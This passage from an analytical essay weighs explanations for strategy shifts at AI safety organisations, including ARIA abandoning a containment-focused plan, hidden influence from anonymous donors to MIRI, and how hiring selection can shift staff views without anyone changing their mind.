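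Neither possibility explains why ARIA dropped the original plan. ARIA attributes the decision to the rapid progress of commercial AI, but Dalrymple had also come to trust some AI models more during 2025. If he had begun to think that containing them was less necessary, that would have been another reason to lose interest in the plan. ARIA could have made the decision because of commercial progress alone, so we can't tell from the dates whether his growing trust also contributed.

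### What private donors and hiring could hide

Donors can influence an organisation without leaving a record. A donor might tell a leader over dinner that they would pay for a campaign but not for more mathematics, and the conversation would not appear in any tax return. Two of MIRI's largest gifts, worth $18.5M in total, came from anonymous donors, so outsiders cannot examine those donors' views on its strategy. Leaders may also guess what donors want and drop an idea before anyone objects to it. MIRI's large reserves in 2022 make such pressure less likely, but its leaders knew the reserves would eventually run out.

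Hiring could matter even more over time. MIRI describes its staff as people who "share a loose set of intuitions" about the dangers of advanced AI. Someone who finds those intuitions wrong is less likely to apply or be hired, and more likely to leave. At a hypothetical institute, 8 of 20 employees prefer a halt to research. If seven of the others leave and seven supporters of a halt replace them, support rises from 40% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind.

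This kind of selection could explain why so much of the staff now agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, though not why those two changed their own ranking. Testing this explanation would require a record of how each employee ranked the bets before 2023 and afterwards, and MIRI doesn't appear to have published one.
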